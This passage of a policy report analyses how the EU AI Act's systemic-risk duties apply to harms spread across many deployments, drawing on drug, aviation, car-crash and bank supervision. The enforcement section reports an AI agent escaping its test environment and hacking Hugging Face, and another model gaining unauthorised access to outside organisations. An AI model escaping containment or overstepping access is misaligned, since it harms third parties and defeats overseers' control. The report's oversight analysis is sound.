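Signatories must also look for risks that aren't on the list. They start from broad types, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, and draw on examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes. They then examine the characteristics of each possible risk. The Code classes the three conditions in the Act's definition as "essential". It classes a risk's growth with the model's reach as only "contributing", along with features such as speed and irreversibility. A provider might therefore list loneliness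 as a possible risk and then remove it, because weaker models can also keep people company.

For the listed risks, a signatory must set thresholds based on the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures. This is awkward for manipulation, because a threshold based on capability alone would account for how persuasive a model can be but not how many people it reaches, and limited reach reduced the effect in the eight-week field experiment.

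The Code also lets providers skip some work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on benchmarks, apart from insignificant gains, or raise materially different scenarios. The number of users isn't a separate test. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor but has ten times as many users could qualify, unless its popularity gives the provider reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

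Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that justification, and what it assumes about how other companies will use the model. It must update the report if the model's use changes materially and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

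After releasing a model, signatories must conduct "appropriate" monitoring. The Code gives eleven example methods, such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must take these examples into account but can choose among them. They must also monitor the model in any of their own products that use it. The Code has no equally firm rule about other companies' products.

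Signatories must also report serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

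The time limit for reporting runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. This suits incidents such as a faulty update that disrupts hospitals, and the rules also call for related patterns from monitoring, such as total numbers of near misses. But nobody can attribute a single late appointment to the model. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that indirectly leads to serious harm to someone's health, so a provider might have to report the delays, but only if it had run a large trial and detected them.

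### What deployers must tell the provider

The Code requires providers to keep a detailed description of how other companies build the model into their products, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Providers must also test the model under realistic conditions of use, drawing on integrations they have planned or know about. Neither rule requires them to find out more, but a provider that knew almost nothing about its customers' products would struggle to show that its monitoring was appropriate.

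Under the Act, information mainly goes from model providers to the companies that build on their models. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to these companies, but it doesn't require the companies to report usage figures or outcomes back.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that filter job applications. Deployers of these systems must monitor them and tell the system's provider about serious incidents. For a hiring tool, that provider is the company that sells the tool, which may not be the company that trained the model. Deployers therefore have no general duty to give the model provider data on how the system is used. The model provider can ask for this data in a contract, and the Code's preamble encourages such agreements, subject to data protection law.

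The Commission has the same difficulty, because *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information from the model provider but gives it no power over the pharmacies. *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine a model directly to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The office could therefore check whether a new version was more reassuring about symptoms, but not whether anyone saw a doctor late.

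### Three test cases

**Mass persuasion.** The Code clearly covers deliberate mass persuasion. Harmful manipulation is a listed risk, so a signatory must assess it without first asking whether it is specific to the most advanced models. For example, the signatory has to consider that a company might secretly instruct its chatbot to argue for a policy, as the researchers did in the field experiment.

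An accidental political slant is harder to bring under these duties. If a model leans slightly towards one party because of its training data, nobody is strategically distorting beliefs or targeting anyone. The provider would have to identify the slant separately as a risk to democratic processes, and could then conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

Suppose that 20 large employers use hiring tools built on one model, and the model marks down the same applicants at every company. The fault spreads along the value chain, and Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

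Sorting applications is an ordinary ability, however. The pymetrics algorithms recommended candidates without a general-purpose model, so Article 55 would not have applied to them. The people every tool rejects may also share no protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, in which case their rejections may not breach anti-discrimination law. The high-risk rules will apply to each tool, but they don't require anyone to count the applicants all 20 tools reject. It is therefore doubtful whether Article 55 covers this case, and the rest of the Act covers it only partly.

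Thousands of beginners could download an open-weight model and use it for small cyberattacks whose harm adds up. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exemption. The developer of a model covered by Article 55 must therefore assess this cumulative misuse before release.

The Code's description of cyber risk includes making attacks much easier for newcomers and helping attackers expand their operations, which fits the beginners well. But it also refers to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, and the attacks that British officials described in November 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses. A developer might therefore argue that many crude attacks fall outside the description, but that argument would be strained, since lower barriers to entry are likely to produce such attacks.

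The larger problem comes after release, when the developer can search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse but doesn't receive the attackers' prompts. If the risk proves unacceptable, the Code allows for withdrawing or recalling the model, but that would not remove copies from attackers' computers. Companies that modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals would probably not take on those duties.

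### When an ordinary ability is widely used

The late appointments are the hardest case for the definition because the harm comes from how many people use the model, not from any advanced ability.

The text gives good reason to exclude such harm, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would be redundant if reach alone were enough. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also favour a narrow scope. In a statement published with the chapter, they wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

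Other parts of the Act support the case for including risks that don't come from frontier capabilities. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model because of its impact, and Annex XIII makes the number of users a factor. Designating a model for its reach would achieve very little if its provider could then ignore every risk that didn't come from frontier capabilities. In an older set of questions and answers, the European Commission described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

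One could also argue that a model's reach depends on its capability. People ask chatbots about symptoms because the models are now good enough to trust, so even the harm from a slight slant depends on advanced abilities. But this argument would make almost any fault in a popular model a systemic risk. It is also weaker for the cheaper models that a pharmacy app is likely to use, which may be much less capable than the most advanced ones.

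The narrow reading fits Article 3 better, and a provider that relied on it to leave out the late appointments would have a reasonable defence until a court decided otherwise. The Commission can change the computing threshold and add benchmarks on its own, but changing the definition would require new legislation.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions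 and to use these powers where discussions are not enough.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

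In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this speech and cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research places such testing outside the Commission's authority.

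These were single events with identifiable victims, so the investigation is unlikely to settle whether the Act covers harms that appear only across many deployments. The questions about monitoring are more relevant, because the AI Office could use them to ask each provider what share of its model's use the provider can analyse.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over model providers. For the 16 months before December 2027, the Commission can therefore question the company that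 trained a model about risks across the EU, but companies that sell hiring tools built on that model do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with its powers. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Checking a provider's claim about millions of conversations would take statisticians and health researchers as well as people who can test models.

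### Whether model providers should have this duty

The argument for giving the duty to model providers is that they can see across deployments and can correct a fault everywhere at once. A legal duty also gives them a reason to look for harms they might prefer not to find.

The main objection is that a provider cannot judge many harms without knowing the context. Suppose that a hiring model recommends every qualified applicant and nobody else. For one job, 60 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women are qualified, so the model recommends them equally often. Another job requires a licence that 60 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants hold, so the model recommends women only two-thirds as often as men, which fails the usual US test for adverse impact. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the job really needs the licence. The employer should know this, but the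 model provider may be unaware of the employer.

Providers therefore could not fulfil a duty to guarantee fair results in every deployment. Even without context, though, they can change only the name on otherwise identical applications and check whether the model's rating changes, or test whether successive versions keep rejecting the same people. They can also share the results with the companies that build hiring tools, in line with Article 53. Employers would then be responsible for deciding which requirements the job justifies and for checking who gets hired.

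Even with such a division of labour, nobody would notice the applicants whom every employer rejects. The provider could combine the employers' results if employers had to send them, or a regulator could collect the results directly. A regulator could also cover employers that use other companies' models, and this wouldn't depend on the provider to investigate itself.

Providers' discretion is also disputed. Under the Code, providers decide which unlisted risks count as systemic and propose their own criteria for what is acceptable. This makes sense for dangers that only the developer understands, such as a new ability to evade oversight, but less sense for late medical appointments. Doctors and health authorities know more about that harm than providers do, and the public has a stronger claim to decide how many delays are acceptable.

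## Public registries and fleet-wide safety data

A regulator that wanted to measure population-level harm itself would need a list of the products in use, a count of incidents, and a count of the uses that could have led to one. Without the last count, it could suspect the wrong model. If apps built on model A draw 30 complaints about dangerous advice and apps built on model B draw 10, but people have asked model A about symptoms 10 million times and model B only 1 million times, then model B has the higher complaint rate.

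A regulator can use a public registry to identify which operators to warn about a fault in a model, but only if the registry records which model each product contains.

No regulator has all of this for AI. US agencies have built parts of it for medicines, aircraft and self-driving cars, with mixed results.

### Medicines: sending questions to the data

Trials of a new medicine are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. A 2007 law therefore required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to look for them actively after approval, and the agency built Sentinel, a network of health insurers and other holders of medical records. In April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people enrolled at the time, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

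The insurers don't hand over their records. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* describes how a study works instead:

1. Each organisation converts its records into a common format, so that a diagnosis or a prescription looks the same everywhere.
2. The operations centre writes one program to answer the FDA's question and sends it to the organisations.
3. Each organisation runs the program behind its own firewall and returns the results, usually as totals. If a question requires data about individuals, the organisation leaves out names and other direct identifiers.
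4. The centre combines the results and passes them to the FDA, in most cases without naming the organisations.

Sentinel's pilot programme helped to settle whether newer rotavirus vaccines carry a small risk of intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and in 1999 a manufacturer withdrew an earlier vaccine against it because the vaccine was associated with intussusception. That vaccine had led to one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The makers of two newer vaccines ran trials large enough to detect a risk of that size, but not a much smaller one.

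A later US study of one of these vaccines, RotaTeq, covered 309,844 first doses and found no significant increase in intussusception. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) points out that this study could not rule out a risk of up to one extra case per 65,287 infants. Studies in Australia and Mexico had meanwhile suggested that the newer vaccines did carry some risk, so the FDA turned to the records of three insurers. With 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq, the researchers found 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants (MDedge), almost exactly the risk that the smaller study could not rule out.

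It amounts to about eight extra cases among half a million infants. So few cases can stand out because the condition is rare at that age. At the background rate Yih and colleagues cite for nine-week-olds, only about four of these infants would have had it in the three weeks after a dose anyway. There are far more late appointments, about 10,000 a year, but they don't stand out among 1.5 million others.

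In their main analysis, Yih and colleagues compared cases in the three weeks after a dose with cases among the same vaccinated infants in the next three weeks, adjusting for age. This method needs no unvaccinated children, which would make it attractive for studying a technology that nearly everyone uses, but it requires an exposure with a known date and a harm that follows soon afterwards. It might therefore work for bad advice about a medicine, but would not work for loneliness that develops over months of daily chats.

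Sentinel has been better at testing suspected harms than at finding unsuspected ones. The FDA also uses it to search for unexpected side effects of widely used new drugs. By the 2025 assessment, these searches had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the agency closed both after a preliminary look.

An AI version would also lack data on who had used a chatbot. Insurers have records of vaccinations and hospital visits because they pay for them, but they don't pay for chatbot conversations and so have no record of them. Researchers could use Sentinel to count late diagnoses, but not to identify which patients had asked a chatbot first.

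### Aviation: pooling flight data

The business aviation association NBAA notes that many aircraft operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. An airline that gets a few odd cockpit alerts near one airport can't easily tell whether its own crews are at fault or every airline has the same problem there.

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to answer such questions. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and safety reports from their crews. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, safeguards the data in de-identified form. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing*, a board of government and industry representatives decides which studies to run, and participants receive the results and industry benchmarks to compare themselves against.

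McCollum writes in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that the programme began with four airlines and grew to 46, which account for more than 99 per cent of US airline operations. In one study, analysts looked at warnings that an aircraft was about to hit high ground. Pilots thought some warnings were wrong or overcautious, and might have learned to ignore real ones. By combining several sources of data, the analysts identified why the alerts went off when aircraft were not at risk. McCollum was writing for MITRE, which ran the analysis, and does not say how many needless alerts the study eliminated.

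ASIAS did not prevent the collision of 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and a PSA Airlines passenger jet hit each other near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Earlier close encounters had given plenty of warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident. FlightGlobal gives the total as 15,214 encounters.

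ASIAS analysts had access to these data but did not actively monitor them. PSA took part in ASIAS but could not see the data. The Army did not take part, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The FAA had the widest view. Its software generated 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport in the three years to May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classified none as a near collision. There was also no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of the number of such events conflicted.

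Better data would not have been enough to prevent the collision. Homendy describes evidence that staff at the airport's control tower had identified a hotspot where the aircraft later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter routes. They met resistance within the FAA. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its routes and data, and to act on recommendations, as part of the probable cause, and the absence of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor.

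An organisation that held all 5,000 pharmacies' counts could fail in the same way. It would need someone assigned to look for late appointments, with a definition of "late" and enough authority to get the model changed.

### Self-driving cars: reporting individual crashes

Unlike participation in ASIAS, crash reporting for automated vehicles is mandatory. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes above a set severity if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The form covers the version of the automated system, the place, the conditions and any injuries. NHTSA publishes much of this information, and its investigators look for patterns that might justify a recall.

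In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles after identifying a pattern in four crash reports. In each crash, the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. Each driver knew of only one crash, but Tesla had submitted all four reports and could have noticed the pattern itself.

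NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. A company with more cars on the road will have more crashes, and one whose cars send back data automatically will learn about more of them. NHTSA therefore warns against using the crash counts to rank companies. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential, and Tesla has often done so.

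### Finding a signal in reports alone

Medicines regulators have long had to rely on reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, without knowing how many people took the drug. Analysts search these reports for a "signal". *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the World Health Organization uses this word for reported information about a possible causal link between a drug and a harm that was previously unknown or poorly documented.

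A standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of a product's reports that concern one harm with the same share for all other products:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose a public body has collected 10,000 complaints about health chatbots, some from people who put off seeing a doctor after reading a reassuring answer.

| | Delayed care | Other complaints | Total |
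|---|---|---|---|
| Products built on model M | a = 60 | b = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Products built on other models | c = 80 | d = 7,920 | 8,000 |

Delayed care makes up 3 per cent of the complaints about model M and 1 per cent of all other complaints, so the PRR is 3. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.2 to 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more is worth investigating if it is based on at least three reports and is statistically significant. Analysts often calculate several such measures. In *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the PRR and three alternatives to 20 years of FDA reports about the acne drug, then checked the results against European reports.

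The ratio has the great advantage that uniform under-reporting doesn't affect it. If users report one problem in ten, whatever the problem and whatever the model, all four numbers shrink equally. But reporting is rarely uniform. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* includes under-reporting, duplicate reports and "stimulated reporting" among the weaknesses of these databases. Each of the following changes could happen without any change in how many people model M harms:

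- Users of model M become half as likely to connect a delay with the chatbot. Their reports of delayed care fall from 60 to 30, and the PRR drops to 1.5.
- A newspaper story about model M's reassuring answers prompts 40 of the 60 reports. Without the story there would have been 20, and a PRR of 1.0.
- Model M suffers an outage that brings in 4,000 complaints about lost service. Delayed care is now 1 per cent of its complaints, and the PRR falls from 3 to 1.

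The PRR also compares models only with each other. If every model has the same blind spot, the ratio will be close to 1 however many people are harmed.

Under-reporting can be severe even among professionals. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year through one reporting system of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National, while radar data show that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airliners about 67 times a year. The timing of reports can be a useful clue even when their total is not. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes an early analysis of 160 reports of intussusception after RotaTeq vaccination, which found no increase over the following three weeks, although cases clustered in the first week. Similarly, a burst of complaints in the week after a model update would be worth investigating regardless of the proportional reporting ratio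 (PRR).

All of this requires the reports to identify the model. The 60 complaints might concern 50 apps, with one or two each, and would look like noise if sorted by app. Patients may never report late appointments, since they seldom suspect the chatbot.

### Why Waymo has a denominator and chatbots don't

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, can calculate a crash rate directly. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to the analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

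Waymo operates its whole fleet, so it can log every mile. Injury crashes are hard to overlook, and a rate for human drivers can be calculated from crash and mileage records. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can compare its crash counts with the reports it must send to NHTSA.

Even 270 million miles is too few to compare death rates precisely. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so that distance would produce only about three at the same rate. An average rate can also hide a cluster of crashes after a faulty update.

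Measuring the rate of harm is harder for a chatbot company than for Waymo. Every mile driven carries some risk of a crash, but a conversation about a recipe carries no risk of delaying a doctor's appointment, so it shouldn't count in the denominator. The right denominator for delayed appointments would be the number of times people who needed a doctor asked the model about their symptoms. A provider can estimate that number only for the traffic it stores, and it doesn't see the delayed appointments. It also has no comparison rate for similar people who don't use the chatbot, whereas Waymo has one for human drivers.

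### Existing records of AI products and incidents

Several registries and databases already cover AI, but none combines a list, a count and a denominator.

| Record | Products listed | Incidents | Exposure | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | High-risk systems, once the rules apply | None | None | No dedicated field |
| EU serious-incident reports | None | Serious incidents that companies learn about | Not routinely | Yes, if the model provider reports |
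| China's generative AI filings | Services offered to the public | None | None published | Yes, for products built on a filed model |
| AI Incident Database | None | Harms that became public | None | Only if the sources identify it |

The EU AI Act requires companies to register most of the high-risk systems it names, such as hiring tools, in a public database. Each entry lists the maker, the system's purpose, a short account of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is available. If 20 employers used hiring tools from several makers, all built on one model, the database would list the tools but not show that they shared a model. An app that answers everyday questions about symptoms would probably not be listed. Under the Act's separate rules on serious incidents, reports submitted by a model's provider name the model, but they don't have to include how many people used it.

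China comes closest to recording the link between product and model. Companies must file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the services are offered to the public and can influence opinion. If a company builds its product on a model that someone else has filed, it registers the product with a local office, and the regulator tells it to display the model's name and filing number. This would make it much easier to find the products that share a fault. However, the filings don't cover tools that a company uses only internally, and they were designed to control content rather than count harm.

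Volunteers and non-profits run most AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that such databases cover only tangible harms and leave out near misses, which make up most of what aviation analysts study.

Even sorting the incidents is difficult. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) uses records from three databases of software flaws and from AIAAIC, a database of AI-related harms and controversies. Three language models tried to place 6,639 incidents in 20 categories of security risk and found no suitable category for 2,394 of them (36 per cent). In a sample of 1,200 that a person checked, the share was about 38 per cent.

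Lambros and Wilson blame their keyword searches, not the categories, for the leftover incidents. The searches picked up anything that mentioned AI, whether or not a language model was involved. They describe the leftovers as real harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But only 342 of the 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of the leftovers must have come from the databases of software flaws, and many of those may not describe harm to anyone. The 36 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of AI harm that is unfamiliar. The result still shows that a body that counted incidents with a list of security risks would have no category for a biased hiring tool.

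The incident counts also corresponded poorly to security practitioners' concerns. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, as the greatest risk, but it came 12th by number of incidents. Misinformation, which they ranked 13th, came second. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. Either ranking could mislead a regulator that relied on it alone.

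### Costs, secrecy and false alarms

Adding the model's name and version to every incident form would cost very little. Most companies know which model they pay for, although some may not know which model a supplier's product uses. A good denominator costs much more because somebody has to classify conversations, and data on outcomes costs more still. Sentinel is affordable partly because insurers already keep the records, but specialists still had to review the medical notes of possible cases for the vaccine study.

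Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a list of products and the models inside them is also a list of each provider's customers. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about applications and usage only with governments, but share reports of incidents and near misses with other developers and independent experts as well. That division seems sensible. Under their proposal, only developers that contribute would receive this information, which gives companies a reason to join. But the rule could also keep information from those who need it, as the Washington collision shows. The Army contributed nothing to ASIAS, but its pilots were among the people who most needed to know about the close encounters. A public body should be free to warn whoever can remove a hazard, including companies that have shared nothing.

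Any broad search will produce false alarms. If analysts check 50 models for 200 kinds of harm, they make 10,000 comparisons. If chance alone triggers an alarm in one of every 1,000 comparisons, they will get about 10 false alarms. Even if they also detect four of five real problems, most of the alarms will be false.

That would be hard to tolerate if each alarm required a study like the one on RotaTeq. But many alarms about AI are quick to check. In an afternoon, analysts can ask a model 1,000 questions about symptoms and compare its answers with those of other models or an earlier version, which they could never do with a vaccine. If the model's answers are no more reassuring than the others, analysts can usually dismiss the alarm. If they are more reassuring, analysts can ask the provider to correct the model without first proving how many people saw a doctor late.

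A registry would help most with faults that at least some users recognise, such as dangerous advice about medicines or a faulty update. A few reports naming the model could lead to a warning for thousands of products within days. For the late appointments, a registry would mainly help researchers identify which pharmacies to approach for a trial.

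## What bank supervision teaches about risk no single firm can see

A registry counts harm that has already happened. Financial authorities also try to estimate in advance how much damage firms could do together. They call this macroprudential supervision, which means overseeing the financial system as a whole rather than each firm. In this section, "systemic risk" has its financial meaning, not the one in the EU AI Act.

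### Why safe banks can make an unsafe system

A financial system can be unsafe even if every bank in it is safe, for example because of a fire sale. Thinking otherwise is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of each part is true of the whole.

Suppose ten banks each hold £100 billion of bonds, paid for with £95 billion of borrowed money and £5 billion of their shareholders' money, or equity. A safety rule limits the value of each bank's bonds to 20 times its equity, and every £100 billion of bonds sold lowers the price by 1 per cent.

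Bad news then lowers the value of the bonds by 1 per cent. Each bank now has £99 billion of bonds and £4 billion of equity, so the rule allows it only £80 billion of bonds. It sells £19 billion and repays some of its debt. If only one bank had to do this, the price would fall by 0.19 per cent and the bank would lose about another £0.15 billion. But all ten sell, so the price falls by 1.9 per cent and each bank loses another £1.5 billion on the bonds it kept. That puts every bank over the limit again, and after a second round of sales each has about £1 billion of equity left. Selling to protect themselves has cost the banks nearly £3 billion each, on top of the £1 billion each lost from the bad news.

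A supervisor who checked the banks one at a time would find that each had obeyed the rule and reduced its own risk.

In a speech in 2000, Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, separated two aims of supervision: preventing the failure of individual institutions and limiting the cost of financial distress to the economy. For the second aim, he compared the financial system to an investor's portfolio, where what matters is how much the holdings could lose together. In 2003 his colleague Claudio Borio worked out what this meant for supervisors. Someone who supervises a single bank can treat risk as coming from outside and ignore how closely the bank's losses match those of other banks. Someone who supervises the whole system has to focus on those correlations and recognize that the banks' own reactions create part of the risk. Most of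 the rules that put these ideas into practice came only after the 2008 crisis.

The pharmacy companies' yearly reviews have the same weakness as bank-by-bank checks. But the late appointments differ from a fire sale because one pharmacy's two extra delays don't cause delays anywhere else, so the harm simply adds up. A closer parallel would be 5,000 apps that respond to news of a virus by telling everyone with a cough to go to hospital. Each app's advice is cautious and easy to defend. If all the users follow it on the same evening, the hospitals fill up and people with heart attacks have to wait. To foresee that, an assessor would have to study how the products affect one another as well as add up their results.

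### The main tools, and what they would measure in AI

Before 2008, much of the danger in the financial system was hidden. The insurer AIG had become connected to many other firms, but even the firms it had contracts with couldn't see most of its exposures, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). Governments have since required firms to report derivatives trades to central databases. They also introduced a 20-character code for each legal entity, so that supervisors can recognise the same company in different records.

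The AI equivalent would be a code for every model version, which deployers would include in contracts and incident reports. A supervisor could then count how many hospitals depend on one model, directly or through a supplier. If deployers also reported how often their products failed each day, the supervisor could estimate the correlation between failures.

Stress tests estimate whether banks would survive a hypothetical crisis. In 2009, US authorities tested the 19 largest US banks against the same severe recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Because every bank faced the same scenario, the authorities could add up the losses. Such tests are worse at capturing how banks react to each other. The Bank of England later asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a single market shock, then studied how their responses would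 interact.

A regulator could similarly ask the 5,000 pharmacy apps what they would do if their model became unavailable for three days. Suppose they all plan to switch to the same second provider, which has room for only 1,000 of them. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but four out of five would fail. An outage is the easier case because everyone can imagine one. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that traditional stress tests, which track what banks owe each other, don't do well at capturing a flaw in a shared model. To look for shared blind spots, the regulator would have to ask all the widely used models the same questions about symptoms and count the errors they share.

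Some banks would endanger the rest if they failed. Supervisors score large banks on size, connections, how hard they would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. The banks with the highest scores, about 30 worldwide, must hold extra capital equal to between 1 and 3.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets.

A comparable score for AI models could include how many people rely on a model for important decisions and how long customers would need to replace it. The pharmacy model would score highly because it has 10 million users. The extra requirement for its provider might be to release updates in stages, keep the previous version available and pay for trials that measure what happens to users. A capital requirement would not work because capital absorbs a bank's losses but would not prevent delays in users' medical care.

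Finally, banks depend on suppliers that are not banks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers worldwide, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. A bank would have known that it used CrowdStrike, but not how many other firms would need the same repair on the same day. An EU law that has applied since January 2025 requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and allows authorities to designate a supplier as critical and inspect it. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

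This is probably the most useful tool to copy. It uses deployers' contracts, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal its customers, and it gives the authority access to a company outside the industry that the authority supervises. A health regulator could collect such registers from pharmacies and hospitals, count how many depend on each model, and inspect the providers of the most widely used ones. Like an AI bill of materials, though, the registers would not show whether a model was harming anyone.

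### CoVaR, a measure of one firm's link to the system

Banks often describe their risk with a number called value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's 95 per cent VaR is £16 million a day, it expects to lose no more than that on 95 days in 100. VaR describes a bank in isolation. In *CoVaR* (2016), the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended it to the whole system by asking how bad the system's losses could be when a particular bank is in trouble:

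Pr(system's loss ≤ CoVaR | state of bank i) = 95%

The vertical bar means "given". The authors then compare two states of the bank:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when bank i's loss equals its VaR − CoVaR when bank i has a median day

Suppose that the system's daily losses vary around zero with a standard deviation of £100 million, and that two banks' losses each vary around zero with a standard deviation of £10 million. Bank A's losses have a correlation of 0.8 with the system's, and bank B's have a correlation of 0.2. If all the losses follow a bell curve, the results in millions of pounds are:

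| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own VaR | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| CoVaR on the bank's median day | 98.7 | 161.2 |
| CoVaR when the bank's loss equals its VaR | 230.3 | 194.1 |
| ΔCoVaR | 131.6 | 32.9 |

A supervisor who looked only at VaR would treat the two banks alike, but bank A's bad days coincide with much larger losses elsewhere. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that real institutions' VaR was also a poor guide to their ΔCoVaR. ΔCoVaR doesn't establish cause, since bank A may cause losses at other banks or the same recession may hit them all.

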